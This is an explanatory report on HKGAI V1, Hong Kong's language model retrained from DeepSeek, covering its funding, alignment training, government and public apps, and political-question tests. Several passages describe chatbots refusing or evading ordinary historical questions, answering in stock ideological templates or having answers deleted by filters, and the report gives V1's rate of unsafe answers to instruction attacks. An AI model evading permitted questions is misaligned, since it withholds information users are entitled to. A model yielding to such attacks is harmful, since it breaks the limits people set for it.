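# HKGAI V1: Hong Kong's Government-Backed Language Model Built on DeepSeek

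## What is HKGAI V1, and how was it made from DeepSeek?

HKGAI V1 is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), a government-funded laboratory, launched it on 25 February 2025. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) leads the laboratory, and the university's provost, Guo Yike, is its director. HKGAI made V1 by taking a model from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, and training it further on Hong Kong material. DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, which are trained parameters that others may download, run and retrain. V1 works in Cantonese, Mandarin and English, and it powers HKPilot, a document assistant for civil servants, and HKChat, a chatbot app for the public. The fullest account is *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the developers' own technical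 report, which Guo co-wrote. It presents V1 as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state or region builds or controls itself to fit its own laws, language and values.

Hong Kong was a British colony until 1997 and is now a special administrative region of China. Under "one country, two systems", the city keeps its own common-law courts, currency and border, while Beijing handles defense and foreign affairs. The mainland's filtering system, which blocks many foreign websites, does not cover Hong Kong. Most people there speak Cantonese, which *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on a separate Cantonese model, describes as mutually unintelligible with Mandarin and as the city's de facto official spoken language. A model trained mostly on English and mainland Chinese text can therefore serve Hong Kong poorly even if it is fluent in Mandarin.

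### A city without ChatGPT

*Hong Kong unveils its first homegrown AI model*, published by Our China Story, reports that the government wanted a local model because ChatGPT, which had arrived by early 2023, was not available in Hong Kong. Sun Dong, the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, said at the launch that the government called in local professors and research teams and set up HKGAI within a few months. ChatGPT was unavailable because OpenAI had left Hong Kong off its list of supported places. On the mainland, the state's firewall also blocks it.

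OpenAI tightened that restriction in July 2024. According to ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool*, it emailed some users to say that it would take extra measures from 9 July against connections from places not on the list, and gave no reason. The tighter restriction made it easier to argue for a local tool, but it cannot explain HKGAI's founding about nine months earlier. Sun said on the radio in July that the government had to start such a project because Hong Kong would struggle to get companies like Microsoft and Google to subsidize it.

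OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, in a copy from mid-2026, still omits Hong Kong. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, does not serve the city either. Its revised policy, in force since 12 November 2026, states explicitly that the restriction covers people working in Hong Kong for foreign companies and Claude models bought through cloud platforms, according to 森焱 (2026), in *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制*. Anthropic called this a clarification, and Hong Kong was already off its list. In June 2026, the bank JPMorgan had removed Claude from the approved tools of its Hong Kong staff over licensing terms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*. A regional notice from Claude also appeared during a lecture by the physicist Edward Witten at HKUST, HKGAI's home campus, as 森焱 (2026) reported in *菲爾茲獎物理學家科大演講開 Claude 遇地區限制 香港不在支援名單*. Unlike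 OpenAI, Anthropic has published reasons for its regional limits. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", in particular laws that can compel companies under the control of authoritarian governments to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

Google, by contrast, announced on 16 March 2026 that it would open the web version of its Gemini chatbot to everyone in Hong Kong, with the mobile version to follow, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Leung (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini AI chatbot is finally available in Hong Kong* that the app was climbing to the top of the App Store charts within days. Hong Kong residents can now use at least one leading American chatbot without a workaround, so the argument that they need a local model for access is weaker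 than it was in 2023. The argument about language and local knowledge remains. So does the argument about control, because a foreign company can stop supporting Hong Kong at any time, but nobody can take back weights that HKGAI has already downloaded.

### The center and its money

HKGAI dates from October 2023. HKUST set it up with four other tertiary institutions, using money from InnoHK, a government program for research centers, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post. HKUST's 2024–2025 annual report names Guo and Xue Wei, a professor at the university, as leaders of the work on the models.

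The cost of V1 is unknown. In *LCQ7*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in April 2025, Sun put HKGAI's research and operating expenditure at around HK$235 million (about US$30 million) and said the government kept no breakdown for individual models or applications. He did not state what period the sum covers. It pays for the whole center, including speech, legal and document tools, so it can't tell us what retraining one model cost. The center has also received private money. *Codebreakers of tomorrow* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and the property developer Sino Group donated HK$200 million in March 2025, mainly for the computing power and staff behind a public app. In November 2025, Guo told the South China Morning Post that the center would rely on donations from then on.

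### The base model and the chips

The document assistant that HKGAI offered to civil servants in 2024 ran on a model that the center said it had developed independently, ABC News reported. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and HKGAI switched to building on DeepSeek. 谢 (2026) reports in *香港故事丨AI“香港仔”来了*, a feature for the state news agency Xinhua, that the optimization that followed took just over a month. According to China Daily, Sun and Guo both spoke at the launch of about eighteen months of work, a figure that makes sense only if it includes work on the earlier model. Sun said that HKGAI contributed its data processing and DeepSeek the parameters. Guo told Lu and Zhang that the two teams communicated frequently about technical matters, but he did not describe what they discussed.

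It is hard to establish which DeepSeek model supplied the parameters. The candidates are V3, a general chat model from December 2024, and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base further to reason. Han and colleagues mention only "Deepseek" and its architecture. They report that V1 has 685 billion parameters, which fits either model. DeepSeek's model card for V3 lists 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because the model routes each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. The downloadable files contain a further module of about 14 billion, which brings the total to 685 billion, and R1 is the same size.

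Some evidence points to R1. The Xinhua feature names it as the release that opened a better path for the project, and when Han and colleagues cite DeepSeek as an off-the-shelf model, the paper they cite is the one on R1. On the other hand, they tested an ordinary V1 and a separate "V1-Thinking", which is what one might expect of a team that had retrained V3 for chat and R1 for reasoning. A single base could support both modes too. The base belongs to the V3 family, then, and the published evidence leans toward R1 without settling it. (HKGAI-V3 is something else again: HKGAI's successor model of June 2026, which it built on DeepSeek V4, as Shen, in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*, reported.)

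HKGAI trained V1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to The Star. Han and colleagues do not name the chip, but they describe a locally managed cluster at the center whose capability is "still quite limited". Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits, but Washington banned its export to China in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. Hong Kong had no exemption, because the US Commerce Department had stopped treating the city as a separate destination in December 2020. By early 2025, when HKGAI was retraining DeepSeek's model, exporting an H800 to Hong Kong required a US license. Neither The Star's article nor the technical report explains when HKGAI got its chips or from whom. The date matters because Nvidia could sell the H800 to Chinese customers until the 2023 rule. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s it had stockpiled earlier.

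### Training in local preferences

HKGAI mainly used full-parameter fine-tuning, which is further training that can change every parameter of an existing model. A common alternative takes less computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small added part. Full-parameter fine-tuning gives the developer more room to alter what the model knows, which language it replies in and what it declines to discuss. But Han and colleagues concede that V1's core capabilities and inherent biases are "predetermined by its original training", even though its makers call the model sovereign.

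HKGAI V1 had less local training material than the launch publicity suggested. Launch reports described Hong Kong's largest local knowledge base for a large model, but the technical report describes heavy reliance on public datasets plus a limited, newly created local corpus. Guo told Lu and Zhang that the sources included local media reports and social media, that his team shared data with some Hong Kong newsrooms, and that other material was difficult to obtain. To avoid privacy problems, the team was also generating synthetic data, which is artificial text with no connection to real people.

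HKGAI then did the alignment work, the part of training that shapes how V1 behaves rather than what it knows. It first assembled questions and answers specific to Hong Kong, on values, mathematics, code and engineering. Local annotators then corrected the answers, so each item has a question, an original answer and a correction. Han and colleagues call the design of this dataset the core of value alignment, and say it depends on the number of items, the coverage of topics, and the annotators' consistency and demographic profile. They report none of these, but acknowledge that the annotators' views "may not represent the full spectrum of opinions" in the city.

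HKGAI used these triples to train a second model, HKValue-Aligner, to correct answers. Given a question x and an original answer y_o, training raises the probability that the model produces the annotator's corrected answer y_c. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log μ(y_c | y_o, x), where μ is the probability that the correction model assigns. Once trained, HKValue-Aligner can rewrite answers that no annotator has seen. Each rewrite and its original form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer, so HKGAI could turn a limited amount of human work into a much larger dataset. Han and colleagues describe this as amplifying human feedback, but it also amplifies any slant in the corrections. They also describe a companion technique in which a model learns to write comments on answers, V1 revises its answers based on the comments, and the revisions supply more pairs.

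The pairs feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that a second model, fitted to people's preferences, scores highly. That second model is the reward model. It gives every answer a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into odds, links the numbers to preferences. For two answers A and B to the same question:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

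The probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the gap is 2 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. Scores of 10 and 8 give the same probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences, with a penalty of −log P for each pair, where P is the probability given to the recorded preference. The penalty is about 0.13 if the recorded favorite leads by 2. If it trails by 2, the penalty is about 2.13, and training changes the scores strongly to reverse the order.

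Suppose the question is about a contested political event, A is a cautious answer that keeps to official positions, and B is a frank one. The formula doesn't include accuracy, completeness or law. If the corrections consistently turn answers like B into answers like A, the reward model learns to score caution higher, and the next stage of training makes V1 more cautious, regardless of which answer the facts better support.

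How much more cautious the model becomes depends on the strength of a penalty in RLHF. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing nonsense that scores well. A standard result shows that the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a frank answer 75% of the time and a cautious one 25% of the time, and the cautious answer's reward is higher by 2. The probability of the cautious answer rises to about 71% if β is 1, and to about 95% if β is 0.5. Han and colleagues say that β is fixed but do not give its value.

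The same mathematics can make a model more or less frank, depending on what annotators reward. It could also remove any mainland-style refusals from the base model. The mathematics therefore cannot show which way HKGAI pushed its model. The corrections or the instructions to annotators would show this, but the technical report reproduces neither.

### Search and moderation

HKGAI added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to the retrained model, so that V1 fetches documents when a user asks a question and answers from them. In the design that Han and colleagues describe, one component classifies the intent of a question, another rewrites it for searching, and a retriever looks for matching text in HKGAI's own databases and through tools such as Google and Bing. A short-term memory keeps track of longer conversations. Retrieval lets V1 give the latest box office results, which come out after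 the model is trained. Guo told the South China Morning Post that V1's repeated searches need a great deal of computing power, which the center was short of.

The same system also handles moderation. Before it releases a reply, it checks the user's input and the draft answer, and applies further safety rules that vary by field, such as law or finance. V1's caution can therefore come from at least two sources: the model's parameters, through preference training, and the layer around the model, which HKGAI can change quickly without retraining. The two are difficult to tell apart from outside, and a test of the bare model may not predict how the full system behaves. In HKGAI's own tests on political questions, the refusal rate differed with and without RAG. The choice of documents also matters, because a model that answers faithfully from the documents it retrieves takes on their slant.

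### What the general tests show

The retraining seems to have done little harm to the model's general ability. V1 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge (90.44 against 90.8), and slightly higher on AGI-Eval, which draws on human examinations (88.69 against 87.64). Han and colleagues also report an average over four tests, 84.04 for V1 and 69.74 for R1, but nearly all of that lead comes from the other two tests, which measure safety and values.

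The larger claim is about local knowledge. V1 scored 81.4% on HKMMLU, a test of knowledge about Hong Kong and its languages, compared with 76.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison is meaningful because DeepSeek-V3 had been the best of the models tested in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark. But HKGAI's own researchers helped build HKMMLU. The technical report calls it proprietary, counts it among the center's own evaluation tools, and lists a "Guo, Y." among the paper's authors. This is not evidence of cheating, and the developers state that they did not train V1 on the test data. Still, people who write a test are likely to collect training material with the same ideas about what a Hong Kong model should know. A test by an outside group using new questions would be stronger evidence than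 V1's 4.8-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.

The developers' reading of their results also needs some care. They write that V1 had the highest average of any model on SafeLawBench, a test of legal safety that HKGAI researchers also worked on, but their table shows GPT-4o slightly ahead, 80.3 to 80.0. They attribute V1's lead on HKMMLU to a pre-training corpus rich in traditional Chinese text and Hong Kong material. But DeepSeek did the original pre-training, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 76.6%, so the lead, if it is real, has to come from what HKGAI added afterward.

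## Who uses it, and what has it achieved?

Civil servants began using HKPilot before V1 existed, and the public got HKChat more than a year later.

### HKPilot in the civil service

On 13 July 2024, four days after OpenAI's tighter restriction took effect, Sun Dong said on the radio that his bureau was already testing HKGAI's document assistant. He wanted the whole government to use it by the end of the year, according to RTHK's *'Entire govt to use city's own ChatGPT this year'* (2024). Yiu reported in the South China Morning Post that it was called the "document editing co-pilot application for civil servants". It is now called HKPilot, and it drafts, translates and summarizes documents.

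The trial was meant to help HKGAI at least as much as the civil servants. Sun explained that staff would report problems they found while using the model, and it would improve. The Hong Kong government gave the same reason for starting to use HKPilot in mid-2024 in its written reply to the legislature on 2 April 2025. The Digital Policy Office, which runs the government's digital services, had invited every bureau and department to put forward staff of different grades.

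Most press reports measure the trial by the number of departments, but they differ on what those departments were doing. *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek* (Liu) quoted Sun as saying at the launch of V1 in February 2025 that more than 70 departments "have commenced trials", although its headline referred to use rather than trials. China Daily (2025) wrote that about 70 departments had "test-run" the tool. Since V1 had only just come out, much of that testing must have been of the earlier model. In April, HKGAI was still integrating V1 into HKPilot, which the government described as being in research and development. The number of departments also does not show how many officers each one put forward.

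Han and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that around 20,000 officers in nearly all departments were already using HKGAI's applications, which would be about 12% of Hong Kong's roughly 170,000 civil servants. The figure comes from the developers, covers all of HKGAI's applications rather than HKPilot alone, and does not distinguish people who use a tool daily from people who tried it once. In January 2026, the Commissioner for Digital Policy still listed HKPilot under research and development. 黃 (2026), in *轉型中的數字香港*, placed it there with HKChat and HKMeeting, a tool that writes minutes from recordings, and described the applications as being tried out first inside the government. The Xinhua feature by 谢 in October 2026 reported that HKPilot was established in more than 70 departments, the same number Sun gave for trials twenty months earlier.

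The clearest step toward routine use came in July 2026, when the government's private cloud began to support HKGAI's document tools. The Hong Kong Government's August 2026 press release, *Digital Policy Office leverages AI to enhance 1823 services*, presents this as a way for departments to use the tools with confidential material. The cloud as a whole supports over 60 bureaus and departments and more than 600 digital services, but these figures don't measure how many officers use HKPilot.

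### No figures on time or money saved

Legislator Johnny Ng asked what HKPilot had achieved and how much it had saved. In his written reply of April 2025, Sun said the Digital Policy Office had no information on cost reduction or efficiency from the pilot, which had then been running for most of a year. He expected HKPilot to reduce the manpower needed for general document work "in the longer term". No later evaluation of HKPilot appears to be public.

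The government does give figures for AI projects other than HKPilot. In the August 2026 press release, the Digital Policy Office projected that one tool would cut the work staff do after each call to 1823, the government's enquiry hotline, by 15%, and that another would cut manual data entry by 30%. The Standard reported the same month that a first batch of projects had reduced processing and waiting times by up to 90%. Drafting is harder to measure than a hotline queue, which may partly explain why there are no such figures for HKPilot, but other governments have tried to measure it.

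In a British trial of about the same size, 20,000 government employees in 12 departments and agencies used Microsoft's Copilot assistant from September to December 2024. According to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. Nobody has shown that Hong Kong's 20,000 officers save as much time, but if they did, the total would be about 8,700 hours a day, or the working day of some 1,100 people.

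Even a result like Britain's would not show whether HKPilot makes officers more productive. One British department compared its Copilot users with a control group and found time savings but no evidence that they had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. Participants also noticed invented facts in Copilot's output. An officer who gets a draft in one minute and spends twenty checking it may have gained very little, so an evaluation of HKPilot would have to time the checking too.

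### "Number one in the world" for safety

Two days after the launch, a South China Morning Post reporter asked Sun whether V1 could leak government data. Sun said the model combined DeepSeek's basic infrastructure with "our very good data handling system". He also cited news from that morning that a local company had tested V1 for safety and that it "ranks number one in the world so far". Yau notes in *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety* that the report Sun cited was undisclosed. Sun did not name the company, the test or the other models, or give the scores.

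It is hard to know what to make of the ranking, because "safety" can mean at least three different things here.

The reporter was asking about data security, meaning who can read or copy what an officer types. This depends mostly on the servers, logs, access rules and software around the model, and less on V1's DeepSeek origin. The parameters are a very large file of numbers, and a copy running on a server in Hong Kong does not by itself send anything to Hangzhou. Other parts of the system could still let data out. For instance, when V1 searches through Google or Bing, the search query may include some of what a user types. A model can also memorize text from its training and repeat it to someone else. This risk is relevant because Sun had said that departments were "aiding in training the model". The written reply mentions collecting user feedback but does not specify whether users' documents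 go into the training data.

Safety can also mean resistance to misuse, which testers measure by counting how often they can trick a model into giving harmful help, for example by putting a dangerous request inside a story. A model can score well on political caution, by declining to discuss a contested event or keeping to official positions, and still be easy to trick into writing malicious code.

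Sun was asked about data security and answered with a ranking of models. The test behind it most likely put the same questions to each model and graded the answers. Depending on the questions, the result could support a conclusion about misuse or political caution, but not one about data leaks, because a model's answers don't reveal who has access to its logs. Security engineers test for leaks by trying to break into a system, which doesn't normally produce a world ranking of language models. On misuse, HKGAI's own later results count against Sun's claim. V1 gave unsafe answers to 16.5% of the instruction attacks, a higher rate than either of the two rivals in the test.

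The private cloud is a better answer, at least for civil servants. If HKGAI's tools run on infrastructure that the government controls, the government decides who can see the data. But the cloud arrangement began in July 2026, about two years after the trial started, and the press release does not specify where the tools ran before that. The government says the cloud helps with confidential material, so the earlier arrangement was presumably less suitable for it.

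The written reply promised that HKChat's cybersecurity and stability would be tested before the official launch, including through audits by third-party experts. No audit report appears to be public. HKGAI may not have broken the promise, because it has called the version now in the app stores a trial release, but people have already been using the app for a year. It is also unclear where HKChat's servers are.

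### HKChat and its users

HKUST gave its staff and students free access to V1 in April 2025. Until then, only civil servants could use it, according to HKUST's *Chat with HKGAI V1*. The university added V1 to a platform that already offered GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, among others, so students could choose between V1, an American competitor and a model from the family V1 came from. A count of their choices would have provided a fair comparison and been more useful than another benchmark. HKUST's announcement describes the educational benefits it expected, but the university leads HKGAI and so has an interest in V1's success.

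HKChat, a chatbot for the whole city, needed more money. The HK$200 million donation of March 2025 was for a platform to run it, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *FS witnesses Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and Sino Group donate* (2025). The donation was nearly as large as the government's estimate of the center's entire expenditure.

HKChat drew criticism before it was released. In September 2025, a widely shared video cut from a speech by Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, to a chatbot speaking Cantonese with the wrong tones and drifting into Mandarin. Viewers complained about wasted public money. Annie Lab's fact check, *Misleading*, established with the person who had filmed the chatbot that it was Doubao, a product of the Chinese company ByteDance. When Annie Lab asked about HKChat, an official referred it to Ominiserve, since renamed OmniServe, as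 the developer. So a separate company stands between HKGAI and the public, which bears on who holds users' data.

The trial version came out on 20 November 2025, with little publicity. It answers questions about topics such as bus arrivals, the weather and local law. Within three days it was the top free app in Apple's Hong Kong store, and within a week it had around 90,000 users, The Star reported. 谢 said it had more than 500,000 registered users after 40 days. AI CERTs, a weak source that sells AI certifications, gives figures of 630,000 downloads within two months and 720,000 by April 2026, and attributes the second to HKUST.

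| Time | Reported count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | about 90,000 | users | The Star |
| 40 days | over 500,000 | registered users | 谢 |
| Two months | 630,000 | downloads | AI CERTs |
| April 2026 | 720,000 | "registered downloads" | AI CERTs |

If every one of the 720,000 were a different resident, HKChat would have reached almost a tenth of the city. This is a real success for a local app. But downloads and registrations are cumulative, and none of these figures shows how many people came back. Growth also slowed, from about 12,000 new users a day in December to 6,000 in January and roughly 1,000 from then until April, although the counts behind these estimates are not quite comparable. Competition from Gemini can't fully explain the slowdown, because Google did not open Gemini to everyone in Hong Kong until March. In October 2026, Xinhua was still using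 the 40-day figure from the previous December.

In the first week, users complained most often that HKChat was slow. Guo attributed this partly to the cost of computing power and partly to the effort to give accurate answers. Users also found that HKChat made things up. A few days after the release, Guo said that he was satisfied with it and did not think it was weak on questions about Hong Kong, and that the errors people found would help improve it. In December the developers strengthened the search mechanism to reduce invented facts and reminded users to verify what any AI tool tells them.

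Addressing one of these two complaints can worsen the other, because more searching gives the model more information but takes time and uses some of the center's scarce computing power. The center has no plans to charge for the app, so more users raise its costs without bringing in any money. Guo said the center would consider selling businesses access to the model once HKChat was stable.

We don't know how often HKChat is wrong now, and for some of its uses that matters a lot. In a state news agency's feature, 谢 describes a man of nearly 80 at a community center in Kwun Tong who asks HKChat how to apply for the Old Age Living Allowance and gets a list of the documents he needs within seconds. This is an attractive example of what the app is for, but a confident mistake on such a question could cost somebody money, and one satisfied user doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

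### The move to V3

HKGAI launched HKGAI-V3, the successor built on DeepSeek V4, on 3 June 2026 and announced that HKChat would use it. The new model can run on Chinese chips. Shen reports that HKGAI claims a more than tenfold improvement in "token compression", which means the model has fewer pieces of text to process and can reply sooner. This is relevant to the complaint about speed, but HKGAI's claim doesn't cover how long users now wait.

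A model that runs on Chinese chips is less exposed to US export controls, but it isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Guo said in November 2025 that domestic computing power was "equally expensive".

HKGAI also promoted V3 as a model for agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. Finet's *Agentic Hong Kong* (2026), a copy of the center's press release, calls the result Hong Kong's first "Productivity-grade Super Agent". Guo said that one agent had worked for 28 hours without interruption to produce a research report, and the center claimed an almost hundredfold increase in uninterrupted running time. If that claim is based on the 28-hour run, the earlier system lasted about 17 minutes. The run shows that the software is stable, but not whether the research report was any good, which a user would care about more.

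V3 is also supposed to be better at Cantonese. 谢 describes a breakthrough in recognizing the language and understanding local context, while HKGAI's vice president of engineering, Wang Tianlan, said there was still room for improvement. Han and colleagues tested V1, so their results on safety, local knowledge and political questions may no longer hold for HKChat, which now runs on a model with a different DeepSeek base.

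## How does it answer politically sensitive questions?

In HKGAI's own tests, V1 refused far fewer political questions than DeepSeek-V3 did. It is much less clear whether its answers are accurate and complete, because HKGAI graded them itself, its technical report includes none of the questions or answers, and no independent test of V1 on such questions appears to be public.

### What V1 inherited from DeepSeek

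In January 2025, Hong Kong Free Press asked DeepSeek's app what had happened in Hong Kong in 2019, when protests against an extradition bill grew into sometimes violent unrest (*'Let's talk about something else'*, 2025). The app mentioned the bill and the protests, and added that the Hong Kong government had taken "necessary legal measures" and that the city would overcome its difficulties "under the strong leadership of the central government". When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China. When asked about the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, in which Chinese troops killed hundreds or perhaps thousands of protesters in Beijing, it replied: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." ChatGPT answered all three questions substantively.

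HKGAI retrained DeepSeek's model, not its app, so it matters whether this behavior comes from the model or the app. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says the online app has an override, while the model itself tends to evade certain topics and answer from a particular ideological perspective.

The override is the easiest to see. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan, DeepSeek's app wrote that the island operates in practice as an independent state. Seconds later it deleted the answer and suggested changing the subject. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which DeepSeek began to list Chinese Nobel laureates, but the whole text vanished as the name of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Peace Prize, started to appear. The model had evidently produced both answers, so other software must have removed them.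 That filter is part of DeepSeek's online service, not the downloadable model files, so V1 does not include it.

The other two behaviors can remain in the downloaded model. According to Tang, some keywords and historical events still cause the offline model to skip its normal thinking process and give an unnatural, evasive answer. HKGAI's full-parameter fine-tuning could have weakened these behaviors, left them unchanged or replaced them with new ones.

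A flat refusal could come from either the filter or the model. An answer that stays on the screen, like the one about 2019, more likely reflects the model, although hidden instructions in the app could also shape it.

The language of a question may also affect the answer. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) reports different answers in different languages. When DW asked four further questions about Taiwan in Chinese, the app ignored three and answered the other with official slogans. Later in 2025, Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek-V3 as part of a study with over 100 prompts and found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. DeepSeek may have changed its service in between, or the questions may account for the difference. A political test of a model that works in three languages should at least specify which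 one the testers used, but HKGAI's two tests don't.

### The 300-question test

HKGAI wrote 300 sensitive questions for its Adversarial HK Value Bench, each with opposing "safe" and "unsafe" viewpoints. Some concern Hong Kong issues, while others are typical safety scenarios or instruction attacks, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Human graders sorted the answers from V1, ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

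| Questions | System | Safe | Refusal template | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong-sensitive | V1 | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| | Kimi | 53% | 42% | 5% |
| | ChatGPT | 10.7% | 0.6% | 88.7% |
| Instruction attacks | V1 | 68% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| | Kimi | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| | ChatGPT | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| Typical safety scenarios | V1 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| | Kimi | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| | ChatGPT | 91% | 8% | 1% |

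ChatGPT's 88.7% figure depends heavily on the definition of "unsafe". Han and colleagues define a safe answer as ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of both the People's Republic of China and Hong Kong, and an unsafe one as "controversial, risky, harmful". Accuracy is not among the criteria, so a true answer can count as unsafe because the subject is controversial or because mainland law restricts what people may say about it.

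ChatGPT, summarizing the aftermath of 2019 for Hong Kong Free Press, wrote that the security law Beijing imposed on the city had "significantly curtailed freedoms" and ended hopes for democracy. There is a good deal of evidence for the first claim, and the Hong Kong government would dispute both. A grader following HKGAI's definitions could mark the statement unsafe without considering whether it was true.

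ChatGPT's other results support this reading. In the typical safety scenarios, it had the highest share of safe answers, 91%, and only 1% were unsafe. A model that was unsafe in general would have done badly there too, so the graders probably objected to the political content of its answers about Hong Kong. Some of those "unsafe" answers may still have been slanted or wrong, but nobody outside HKGAI can tell how many without the text of the answers. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, put the same political questions to three Chinese and two American chatbots and found that the American ones occasionally showed negative attitudes toward China.

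V1 gave the most safe answers on Hong Kong issues, so its developers, Han and colleagues, call its performance the strongest of the three. But they also describe Kimi's refusals as "template-based safe responses", and if refusals count as safe, Kimi scores 95% and V1 83%. If refusals are left out, Kimi still scores higher, with 91% of its answers safe (53 out of 58) compared with 82% of V1's (79 out of 96).

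V1's lead over Kimi therefore comes from answering more often. Kimi refused 42% of the Hong Kong questions, while V1 refused only 4%, which is better for someone who wants information. The 17% of V1's answers rated "unsafe" might even include some of its most informative ones.

Han and colleagues do not give the number of Hong Kong questions, but if 0.6% represents a single ChatGPT answer, there were roughly 150 to 180. A sample of that size gives V1's 79% a margin of error of about six points, far too little to explain the gaps between the three systems. The grading is a bigger problem than chance, because we don't know how many people graded each answer, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written it. We also don't know which versions of Kimi and ChatGPT were tested or whether V1 could search. HKGAI did not include a DeepSeek model, so this test cannot show what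 the retraining changed.

That last gap also affects the result on instruction attacks. V1 gave unsafe answers to 16.5% of them. Han and colleagues think the alignment process succeeded in encoding regional guardrails but "may have created new attack surfaces", which they see as a trade-off between compliance and robustness. They may be right, but V1 could also have inherited the weakness from DeepSeek. Its lower refusal rate probably contributes too. V1 refused about half as many attacks as its rivals, and it gave more safe answers and more unsafe ones than any of them.

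### The 100-question test

In a second test, HKGAI put 100 questions to DeepSeek-V3, V1 alone and V1 with its RAG search system. It chose questions on topics that often come up in Hong Kong's media and online discussions, including historical events, social movements, cultural identity, geopolitics and freedom of expression.

| Result | DeepSeek-V3 | V1 | V1 with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 56% | 13% | 0% |
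| "Positive/neutral" | 44% | 87% | 100% |
| "Red-leaning" template | not given | 13% | 0% |

A "red-leaning" answer uses a predefined ideological template, presumably a pro-Beijing one. These made up 13% of V1's answers, but its positive or neutral answers (87%) and refusals (13%) already add up to 100%. The refusals and the red-leaning answers therefore seem to be the same 13 answers, in which V1 declined the question in stock political language. Otherwise, HKGAI must have included some template answers among the 87 it classed as "factually accurate, culturally sensitive, and unbiased", which would make little sense.

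These 13 answers are the best available evidence that V1 retained some of DeepSeek's behavior. The filter on DeepSeek's app can't have produced them. HKGAI probably didn't deliberately train V1 to use such templates, since it presents their absence as an advantage of the version with RAG, but its annotators' corrections could have encouraged them.

In all three columns, refusals and positive or neutral answers add up to 100%. Taken literally, this means none of the three systems gave an inaccurate, insensitive or biased answer to any question it didn't refuse. That is hard to believe of DeepSeek-V3, given how DeepSeek's app had answered Hong Kong Free Press's questions about 2019. HKGAI probably counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as positive or neutral, in which case the test measures only whether a model replied.

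A reply can be as uninformative as a refusal. When Zhang asked DeepSeek about the differing views on the events of June 1989, it praised the Communist Party's development goals instead of answering the question. HKGAI's method would apparently count that reply in DeepSeek's favor. Zhang avoided this problem by coding each answer's behavior (direct, refusal or redirection) separately from its tone and framing.

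The drop in refusals from 56% to 13% is still the strongest sign that V1 is more open than the model it came from. But some of the drop may come from no longer using DeepSeek's app. Han and colleagues record that safety warnings or error messages were "present" when they tested DeepSeek-V3, and moderation warnings normally come from an online service rather than the model itself. If HKGAI sent its questions to DeepSeek's own service, the filter there may have caused some of the 56 refusals, and retraining would then explain less than the full difference of 43 between the two models. Running DeepSeek-V3 on HKGAI's own servers would have avoided this ambiguity, but Han and colleagues do not specify whether they did so.

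The fall in refusals from 13% to zero with RAG is plausible, because the retrieved documents provide material for an answer other than a stock phrase. But HKGAI doesn't report a result for DeepSeek-V3 with the same search system, so we can't tell whether search would have helped that model just as much. V1 could also still refuse occasionally. If its true refusal rate were 3%, the chance of no refusals in 100 questions would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

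HKGAI also checked whether each system avoids "hard red lines", meaning violations of safety, ethical or legal guidelines. V1 with RAG answered all 100 questions without a violation by HKGAI's standards, but V1 alone did not pass. This result is harder to interpret, because the full system could have passed by giving balanced, well-sourced answers or by leaving out anything that would break the guidelines. Users would find an omission in a fluent answer much harder to notice than a refusal, which they can see and respond to by looking elsewhere.

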